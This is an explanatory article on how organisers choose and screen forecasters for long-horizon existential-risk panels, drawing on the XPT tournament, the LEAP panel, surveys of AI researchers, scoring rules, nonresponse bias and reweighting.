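# Choosing forecasters for long-horizon and existential-risk panels

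## What makes it hard to choose forecasters for distant questions?

A forecasting panel is a group of people who estimate the probabilities of future events for an institution or researcher. Many panels forecast events a few months away, such as changes of government or the course of a negotiation. Others forecast events decades away, such as human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one such project in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey about the future of artificial intelligence.

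Choosing forecasters for long-horizon questions is hard because the answers will emerge only after ten years or more, or never. If a question closes next spring, a poor choice of forecasters will show in the results, but for a long-horizon question the panel's organiser has to defend the choice on other grounds.

### Forecasts, resolution and scores

A probability forecast states how likely a person thinks an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. For some hazards, the number comes from counting past cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an annual risk of death in the United States of 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count, so a forecaster reports a degree of belief based on the evidence. Some thinkers, including John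 Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that probabilities apply to unique events at all. The practical case for numbers is that words convey likelihood less clearly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean a higher probability.

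An organiser resolves a question by comparing it with what happened, using criteria fixed in advance. One question in Mellers and colleagues' chapter was whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. It is easy to resolve because it has a date and an observable outcome. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test" for wording, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. They concede that a phrase like "formally declared nuclear power" can fail this test.

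Once a question has resolved, the organiser can score the forecast, usually with the Brier score. Brier (1950) introduced this measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, having devised it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, and some later research keeps that scale.

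Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports some probability *q*. The expected score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². This is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.7, and rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score that favors honest reports in this way a proper scoring rule.

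A good score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone is not much use. In Brier's worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions without distinguishing the wet ones from the dry ones, and would have scored 0.21 on the single-gap scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.10, because they tended to be higher when rain was coming.

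A single score is weak evidence of a person's skill. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a long run of questions can separate the two. A track record, meaning a person's accuracy on resolved questions, therefore takes time to build. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes forecasting seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each. Researchers also have to adjust for how hard the questions were, usually by comparing each person with others who answered the same question.

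### Two kinds of panellist and four routes

Seasons of that kind produced the superforecasters. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a set of geopolitical forecasting tournaments called ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation). A superforecaster is a person who finished a year of ACE in the top 2% for accuracy, or whom the company Good Judgment Inc. later added to its pool because of their results on its public platform. Superforecasters therefore have a record of accurate forecasts, but not necessarily knowledge of any particular subject.

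A domain expert is someone an organiser chooses for knowledge of the subject, as shown by publications, job or training, regardless of forecasting record. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that an organiser can find experts by reading résumés, but can find skilled forecasters only where someone has tracked their accuracy. The definition of "expert" is therefore loose. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They would have preferred an examination like those that certify doctors and lawyers, but lacked the means to hold one. One person can be both a domain expert and a superforecaster.

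Organisers fill panels by four main routes:

- They can hire from a superforecaster pool. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the company's pool has nearly 200 professional members.
- They can recruit from the leaderboard of a public forecasting platform. Good Judgment's own platform has more than 100,000 users, and its top performers can qualify for the professional pool, so this route also feeds the one above.
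- They can give candidates a short test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes one hour, where a tournament needs months to find skilled people.
- They can invite domain experts on the strength of their work.

Many projects will want more than one kind of forecaster. The XPT, for example, brought together superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

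### The missing outcome

Every way of choosing forecasters involves a screen, which is any test or threshold that decides who joins a panel or whose forecasts count for more. The usual way to judge a screen is by its predictive validity, meaning how well its results predict the performance the organiser cares about.

For example, a company might give a reasoning test to everyone who applies for a sales job. It hires some applicants with high marks and some with low ones, and a year later it looks up how much each has sold. If the people with high marks sold more, the test has predictive validity for that job. If marks and sales are unrelated, the company should drop the test, even if the questions looked sensible. Predictive validity is usually reported as a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when marks and sales have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The result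 holds only for that job, since a test that predicts sales may not predict how well someone does bookkeeping.

Researchers can test which traits predict forecasting skill as long as the questions resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 possible signs of skill from over 20 papers and compared how strongly each one correlates with accuracy. For questions about the coming year, researchers can measure accuracy within months.

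Panel organisers cannot choose forecasters by their scores on questions such as extinction by 2100, partly because those scores would come too late. In 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters about nuclear war over the following 100 years, and nobody can finally settle those questions until 2097. A government that wants to reduce a risk this decade cannot wait that long. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon have a debatable bearing on the long-run danger, while the most directly relevant questions may take decades to resolve.

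Waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct would not show who forecast the risk well either. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), one who said 1% gets 0.0001, and one who said zero gets a perfect score. The lowest forecast therefore scores best whenever anyone is alive to check, whether the risk was negligible or humanity was lucky.

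A long series of separate rare events would be more informative than a single one, but the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. A wrong forecast adds an average penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the true one. A forecaster who says 50% when the truth is 70% is penalized 0.04 on average. One who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% is penalized 0.000081, roughly 500 times less, despite understating the risk tenfold. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for this reason. It uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This penalizes mistakes about small risks more heavily, but like the Brier score, it can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

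Some questions have no outcome to check forecasts against, even in principle. For example, policymakers want to know how much a measure adopted today would lower the chance of catastrophe. They will either adopt it or not, and nobody will observe what would have happened had they chosen differently. Karger and colleagues would still ask forecasters such questions, accepting that the answers are counterfactual.

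Slow feedback also makes it harder for forecasters to improve, because people learn by finding out where they went wrong. Karger and colleagues expect forecasters who must wait 10 or 20 years for a result to feel less accountable for their forecasts. They write that "no one knows" who will be best at forecasting existential risks.

### What organisers use instead

Until the outcome is known, organisers have to judge forecasters by their accuracy on near-term questions, their knowledge of the subject, or their agreement with other skilled judges. Each measure can substitute for the missing outcome only if a further assumption holds.

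Superforecaster pools and leaderboards are based on accuracy on questions that close within months, which short tests are designed to predict without the wait. An organiser who uses this accuracy to decide how much weight to give a person's view of 2100 assumes that the abilities behind good short-range forecasts also produce good long-range ones. The two tasks overlap, but they differ in some ways. For example, long-range forecasts require adding up risk over time. If nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues note that some people will average the yearly figures and answer 1%. A question that closes in six months gives forecasters little occasion to make that mistake, so their scores are unlikely to reveal it.

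Organisers can make forecasters' records more relevant by picking near-term questions connected to the distant one. Karger and colleagues propose clusters of early-warning indicators. Their example is a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by 2040. In 2015 experts nominated three early signs of it, looking for ones that would correlate highly with the outcome and little with one another. Forecasters can build a record on such signs within a few years. This adds a second assumption, that the signs do correlate with the outcome, and Karger and colleagues admit they have no objective way to ensure that the people who pick the signs pick well.

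Organisers invite experts for their knowledge of the subject. On nuclear proliferation, Tetlock and colleagues distinguish knowledge of general causes, such as how centrifuges and highly enriched uranium matter, from knowledge of particular cases, such as what satellite photographs of North Korean reactors show. Organisers assume that people with this knowledge also give more accurate probabilities, not just fuller explanations. For that to be true, experts need some way to learn how to turn their knowledge into numbers, normally through feedback on earlier judgments. Their professional interests must also not distort the numbers too much. Tetlock and colleagues expected proliferation experts to see a high risk of proliferation because specialists have career reasons to stress the importance of their own field. Organisers also assume that degrees, posts and publications identify the people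 who have the knowledge.

Agreement with other skilled judges is the least familiar of the three. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for using it on questions that nobody can otherwise score. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe, the organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. If one team's median forecast for extinction by 2100 is 2%, a member of the other team who predicted 3% scores much better than one who predicted 15%, and both can learn this within days.

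The method favours good judgment only if each forecaster's best way to predict the other team is to work out the true answer. Each side must therefore believe that the other is making an honest effort, and the rules must prevent forecasters from colluding or lazily defaulting to some obvious number. The organiser is also measuring closeness to a group, so the group has to be near the truth. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. The organiser also needs some prior reason to call the group skilled. With no outcome to check, that reason must come from its members' accuracy on near questions or their knowledge of the subject, and the organiser has to assume that this accuracy or knowledge carries over to distant questions.

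## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament choose its participants?

The XPT began in June 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them domain experts and 89 superforecasters. The organisers sought experts by advertising and approaching institutions, then chose among the applicants by their publications and work history. They worked with Good Judgment, which already knew who had forecast accurately, to recruit the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so superforecasters made up a larger share of the final panel than of the original one.

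Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers' main report also gives 80 experts, but one of their posts swaps the sizes of the two groups.

### The call for experts

Philip Tetlock's research team began recruiting under another name, the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. Participants would compete on how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasively they explained them. In an early form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team asked only for an email address and promised a longer survey later.

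The full call appeared in spring 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see existential risk as a priority. The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spend at least three hours a week forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. They encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply. Applicants answered questions about their views on existential risk and made some forecasts. Ten would win $2,000 in a draw that gave better odds to those with more accurate forecasts. The organisers say they used the forecasts for the prize draw and applicants' backgrounds to select participants.

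The call offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The minimum commitment was 36 to 48 hours, so someone who did the minimum for the lowest fee would have earned roughly $42 to $56 an hour. That might attract a graduate student, but a senior researcher at an AI company would probably need another reason to join. The call also stressed the good that participants could do and included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. This appeal probably works best on people who already think existential risk matters.

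The organisers also recruited outside the forum by contacting organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories in universities and companies, and by advertising through blogs and Twitter. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the team asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on to experts they knew, and that about 500 people applied.

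### How the organisers screened applicants

Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publication records and work histories. When they disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion. The organisers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. The 80 they selected were 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate, and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity.

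Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly match the number of questions about it. There were more questions about AI than about climate change, so the panel had more AI experts. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on how many places their field had and how many other people applied for them.

Using several raters limits the influence of any one person's judgement, but raters can choose only from the people who apply. The raters also assessed knowledge rather than forecasting skill. This does not seem to have put the experts at a disadvantage so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

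### What "expert" covered

The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. Others were generalists who worked on existential risk at think tanks.

Williams counts 14 people in the biological-risk group, where the main report has 12. Eight of Williams's 14 were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors, one was a professor and two held advisory or strategic posts; some had more than one role. Six specialised in health security, and the rest came from fields such as technology policy, computational biology and infectious-disease forecasting. More than half were still students, so "expert" could mean someone with relevant training and not necessarily an established authority.

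The expert label did not mean that someone worked full-time on existential risk either. In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, working directly on causes related to existential risk in the previous year. Some of the others may still have known a great deal about reactors or machine learning, since a person can master either subject without studying human extinction. Among superforecasters, 11% reported more than 200 hours, so a few of the supposed generalists had worked on the subject more that year than many of the experts.

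The same survey found that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Attendance is a loose measure of involvement, because it includes curious visitors and misses people who follow the movement only online. Even so, the gap is large, and the organisers acknowledge that they recruited heavily from this community.

Several readers of the report suspected that these ties had raised the experts' estimates. Effective altruists have discussed risks from AI and engineered pandemics for years, and an expert who had absorbed those arguments might have entered the tournament already expecting a high risk. But some people join the movement because they have studied the risks and found them alarming, and the attendance figures can't show whether the ties or the concern came first.

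### Domain and non-domain experts

All participants had to forecast the main existential risks, whatever their field. A climate specialist, for example, gave a probability of extinction through nuclear war, and a nuclear specialist gave one for extinction through AI. The organisers classed people as domain experts on questions in their own field and as non-domain experts on the others, and reported the two groups' forecasts separately. They also reported the general existential-risk experts as a separate group.

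A single figure for all experts would mostly have reflected the views of people outside the field in question. Only 12 of the 80 experts, for example, specialised in nuclear risk, and even the AI experts made up only two-fifths of the total.

Reporting the groups separately had a drawback because some were tiny. According to Williams, only seven biological-risk experts completed the survey at the end of the tournament. The median of seven forecasts is the fourth highest, so replacing one recruit could have noticeably changed the published figure. The 73 superforecasters who completed the same survey gave a much more stable median, though it could still be wrong.

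### How the organisers reached superforecasters

Superforecasters' results in past tournaments were already on record, so the organisers did not need analysts to identify them. The organisers approached many of them personally and posted on the forum where superforecasters discuss new projects.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and did not expect to enjoy forecasting them. If others stayed away for the same reason, the XPT's superforecasters were more worried about these risks than superforecasters in general. Three refusals are too few to show how large any such difference was.

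Karger thought that selection among experts might have worked in the opposite direction, because the most worried experts may have preferred to work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours on a tournament. He was less concerned about this, because the XPT experts' estimates resembled those in earlier research. That resemblance is reassuring only if the earlier research used a representative sample of experts, and it too relied on people who agreed to answer.

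A commenter on the EA Forum suggested a different kind of self-selection. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but for a busy scientist, a tournament is a strange way to spend several months. The scientists who agreed to take part may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could die out this century. The commenter offered this as a hypothesis and had no personality data to test it.

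Some participants doubted whether the organisers had applied their criteria strictly. One wrote in an online discussion that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they were not one, and another thought the selection seemed lax. A third said they had found the tournament through a blog and got in with no relevant qualifications. These accounts do not fit the organisers' description of either screen, but they are weak evidence, because the first writer was unsure how the organisers had classified them and the third was not certain that the tournament they had joined was the XPT.

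### Complaints about the description of the experts

The full report on the XPT runs to about 800 pages, but one reader could find only one paragraph describing who the experts were. According to an appendix, the people who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields. The commenter on self-selection pointed out that the appendix does not discuss how they might differ.

Another reader suspected that the organisers had reached biological-risk experts who were unusually worried, and asked for the experts' employers, seniority and previous work. The organisers replied beneath Williams's post that they couldn't give details of participants' institutions and roles because of confidentiality, but they agreed with the suspicion. Several of their recruitment channels had links to effective altruism or existential-risk work, so they expected their experts to be more concerned than, say,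 people attending the Global Health Security Conference. They edited the post to say that the group was unlikely to be representative.

They added that they did not know what a sampling frame for the field, a list of the people a researcher could have invited, would look like. Without one, nobody can calculate what proportion of biological-risk experts took part, or compare those who did with those who did not. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names and employers, but totals for seniority and publications would reveal less about individuals and help readers judge how well the analysts had chosen.

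Karger accepted much of this criticism in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, calling the recruitment of experts "somewhat ad hoc" and the result a "convenience sample". Some of the experts had ties to effective altruism, and some were younger than people usually expect experts to be. Karger would have preferred to choose perhaps 2,000 people by a stated rule and sample from them, so that readers could see which larger group the panel represented.

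Other critics worried, conversely, that the XPT's experts did not make the best case for concern about AI. For a follow-up project on AI risk, the organisers asked staff at Open Philanthropy, its funder, and others in effective altruism to recommend people concerned about AI risk who could argue well. Recruiting this way suits a study of why people disagree, but it makes it even harder to say whom the participants represent.

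*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, calls the two groups "specialists" and "generalists". "Specialist" may be the better word for a group that included so many students, since it describes what people work on without implying seniority.

### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament's 59 questions covered the main existential risks and shorter-term matters such as spending on the largest AI training runs. Participants had to answer a random selection of the shorter-term questions and could answer more.

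They worked through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and participants discussed the questions and revised their forecasts again.
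4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update its own.

Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning as they went. Teams also summarised the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

The organisers worried that discussing how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe might spread dangerous information. Williams explains that participants therefore forecast catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without writing explanations.

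### Payment for accuracy and persuasion

The organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and good arguments. Rodriguez and Harris report that the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the shorter-term questions, using a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, participants voted on which teammates had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

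A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-horizon questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the relevant field would say. Only the predictions about other people earned money for accuracy. The main report mostly uses participants' own forecasts, so its best-known figures for extinction by 2100 come from answers that earned no direct financial reward for accuracy. Participants might still have answered carefully, out of interest or because their teammates would read their reasoning.

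### A separate sample of the public

The organisers also recruited several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them about the same existential risks. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'.

Rodriguez and Harris report that when the organisers went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their probabilities, the median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million. In a later test, the organisers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number.

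The public sample is therefore a poor guide to what screening the experts and superforecasters achieved. Its members answered a survey, whereas XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Any difference between the groups could come from knowledge, forecasting skill or time spent. Similar answers would not prove similar judgement either, because the public's answers changed greatly when the questions were presented differently. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the organisers had not yet tested whether changing the presentation had the same effect on experts or superforecasters.

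### Who stayed to the end

By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These rates imply that about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained. The experts' share of the panel fell from nearly half to about a third.

The organisers reported each group separately, so the change in balance did not by itself alter either group's median. Drop-out would distort a median if the people who left held different views from those who stayed. Williams checked for this in the surveys on pathogens, which 14 biological-risk experts completed at the start and seven at the end. The changes between the two surveys still appeared among the people who had answered both, so drop-out had not caused them. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one small group and one set of questions.

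Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that drop-out was a serious problem for measuring how much discussion changed people's minds, but not for the final estimates. Participants who stayed had barely changed their views, and Karger believed that those who left would not have changed theirs much either. Even if that is right, the experts who stayed could have started with different views from those who left. The first-stage forecasts can help settle this because they include people who later left.

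Some people who stayed in the tournament put little work into it. One participant estimated that only a third of their team joined the discussion, and remembered a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God chose to end the world. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One person had forecast that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A few absurd answers hardly affect the median of a large group, but they could matter in a group of seven.

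Participants gave practical reasons for losing interest. A superforecaster thought that most of the value of the discussions came in the first couple of weeks, yet the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months and spread people's attention over too many questions. Another participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and would have preferred three to five people. A third recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and the organisers no longer required people to post. But another participant found that the best discussions came late, and one kept going because of the money, a sense of commitment and a belief in the value of forecasting.

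Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, saw the same range. Some were excellent, and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Both groups contributed good work, so Karger did not think the quality of discussion was a reason to trust one group over the other.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT should have had fewer questions and more structured debates. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute surveyed about 100 experts instead of asking them to spend four months on an online platform. A survey gives experts less chance to learn from one another but takes far less of their time. Because XPT participants had changed their minds so little, Karger considered first forecasts valuable enough to collect on their own.

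## How are domain experts found, and who does not reply?

The XPT's organisers advertised for experts and chose among those who applied. Other projects start from a list, or sampling frame, which Karger would have preferred. The organisers list everyone who meets a rule, such as "the 200 most-cited authors in the field", and invite all of them or a random sample.

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who accept an invitation differ from those who do not. Suppose 7% of the people on a list of experts take part, and their average estimate of some risk is 10 percentage points higher than the average among everyone else. The panel's average will be 9.3 points higher than the whole list's (93% of 10). If 90% had taken part, the same difference would have caused an error of only one point. A low response rate therefore leaves room for a large error, but there will be no error if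 the people who did not take part hold the same views.

### Surveys of conference authors

Most earlier surveys of AI experts drew their invitation lists from the proceedings of machine-learning conferences. Proceedings are public, so the list is easy to compile, and every author on it has recently passed peer review.

In 2016 Katja Grace and others surveyed authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. They worried that people with strong views would be more likely to reply, so they kept the survey to 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and left its subject out of the invitation. About 21% replied. The team compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. They acknowledge in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that this rules out a large bias from those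 traits but not from traits they did not measure.

Conference lists also miss AI researchers who publish elsewhere. The conference authors surveyed in 2016 gave 2057 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked a broader range of experts almost the same question, and the median answers were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. These differences of four and eight years are small for a forecast about 40 years ahead.

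In 2019 another team contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML meetings and received 524 responses, or 20%. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they report no worrying level of response bias. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a study of AI researchers' immigration preferences that appears to use the same survey, found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, a common pattern in surveys of AI talent. Respondents also had a lower h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

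Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of this kind in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 names from six conferences and journals, which yielded 18,459 working email addresses. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, which they consider typical for such a long list.

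They also kept their invitations vague, so that people's views on the topic would not affect whether they replied. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run into this problem in the early 2010s, when they asked experts about the arrival of human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom feared that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the three who then responded all expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. This is the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared, but three people are too few to tell us much about the 25 who still declined.

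For a panel on existential risk, the most worrying difference between people who reply and people who don't would be how much they had already thought about the danger. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. They looked for response bias and found none that would greatly change their results. But they could ask only the people who took the survey how much they had thought about the risk, so they couldn't compare them on this with the 85% who didn't take it.

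### Four communities of experts

LEAP's organisers set out to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe separate searches for computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry.

For computer science, the organisers began with the 200 people whose AI papers published since 2012 had been cited most. Older researchers have had longer to collect citations, so the organisers added 100 people who had first published within the past 12 years, ranked by citations adjusted for each paper's age. They also invited first authors whose papers reviewers had rated most highly at NeurIPS and ICLR, another major conference, taking more from recent years.

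To find economists, the organisers listed highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth. The lists had more than 300 names, so the organisers kept only people with at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 institution. They also invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from many fields.

For industry experts, the organisers set quotas by company. They made two rankings of AI developers, one by the computing power used to train their models and one by the models' scores on a public leaderboard. From each ranking they sought ten people at each of the top five companies and six at each of the next ten, preferring core contributors to recent models. They also sought randomly chosen technical staff at 30 AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, with larger quotas for the ten that had raised the most. Public information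 on employees was patchy, and this second search produced only 370 of the 550 names the organisers wanted.

The policy list came from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks. The organisers picked five research staff at random from each, or fewer where they ran out of names.

The researchers supplemented the four lists with the 173 people on *TIME*'s 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, of whom 12 joined the panel. When the first invitations brought in too few people, they expanded the lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 by going further down the citation rankings, raising the company quotas and inviting people who had spoken at or attended conferences on the economics of AI. They also sent more invitations to think tanks where few people had replied.

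The organisers asked invited experts to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which added 172 invitees. Asking for opponents should make the panel less likely to fill up with like-minded friends, although the opponents still have to accept the invitation.

A referred expert had to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 citations, or more than 300 for a PhD student or postgraduate researcher. These thresholds excluded only seven of the referred people who enrolled. Members had mostly recommended people who met the standard, so the thresholds had little effect on who was on the panel.

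### Who joined LEAP

Most of the experts on the lists did not take part. The table shows how many completed at least one survey.

| Community | People on the expanded list | Participants | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Industry had by far the longest list and the fewest participants. People in industry may have had less time or worried about confidentiality. Several people who joined LEAP skip certain questions because they have inside information.

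Elsewhere Murphy and colleagues give the number of expert participants as 339. They moved some participants between communities after learning where those people worked, but this would not change the total. The referred experts may explain much of the gap. Even 339 participants would be only about 8% of the expanded list. Some experts also left early. The number completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, and by 4% from the second to the third.

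Superforecasters were much easier to recruit than experts, even at half the pay. The organisers invited 67, and 60 (90%) joined. An expert who completes all 12 surveys in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 a survey, while a superforecaster earns $1,000, or about $83. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, so superforecasters earned roughly $56 an hour and experts $227. The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the timer stopped whenever people left the page, even to do research. Both groups can also win prizes for accuracy.

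The gap in participation fits the suggestion made about the XPT that busy scientists find forecasting projects a stranger use of their time than superforecasters do. The 90% participation rate leaves little room for nonresponse bias among the 67 superforecasters. But they had all previously chosen to enter a forecasting tournament or join a forecasting platform, so much of the self-selection happened before LEAP invited anyone.

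The experts who replied differed from the original list in several ways. The last column below gives the figures after the organisers adjusted for these differences.

| Characteristic | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
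| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The share of people with ties to effective altruism was twice as high among the respondents as on the list. The organisers counted anyone who had endorsed or identified with the movement, had received funding linked to it, worked for an employer that had received such funding, or focused their work on AI safety or existential risk. Someone could therefore qualify without considering themselves an effective altruist. Still, this is the group most likely to have thought about AI risk before the first survey arrived.

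Staff at top laboratories were under-represented by a similar factor. Prominence made less difference, as the top-cited computer scientists who replied averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those on the list.

### What reweighting can correct

Pollsters adjust for known differences like these by reweighting, or counting some answers more heavily than others. Each group's weight is its share of the list divided by its share of the respondents. For experts with ties to effective altruism, that is 0.14/0.28, or 0.5, so each one counts as half a person. For everyone else, it is 0.86/0.72, or about 1.19.

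Suppose 100 experts reply, 28 with ties and 72 without. Those with ties estimate some probability at 40% on average, and the others estimate it at 20%. The plain average is 25.6%. Reweighting to match the whole list counts the 28 as 14 people and the 72 as 86, which lowers the average to 22.8%. This would be the average for the whole list if the people who declined had the same views, on average, as those in their group who replied.

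LEAP's organisers had to adjust for several traits at once, and the adjustments can conflict. An employee of a top laboratory should get more weight (0.18/0.08, or 2.25), but ties to effective altruism should reduce it. The organisers used raking, a standard polling method that adjusts the weights to fit one trait at a time, repeating the cycle until the weighted respondents roughly match the list on every trait. The traits were experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism, employment at a top laboratory and expert community. The organisers gave each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight and used the original list, not the expanded one, as the target for the other traits.

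Müller and Bostrom's survey seems to have over-represented theorists. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts in theoretical AI were more likely than others to answer it and more likely to be concerned about AI's effects. An organiser who knows everyone's field can correct for this by giving the theorists' answers less weight.

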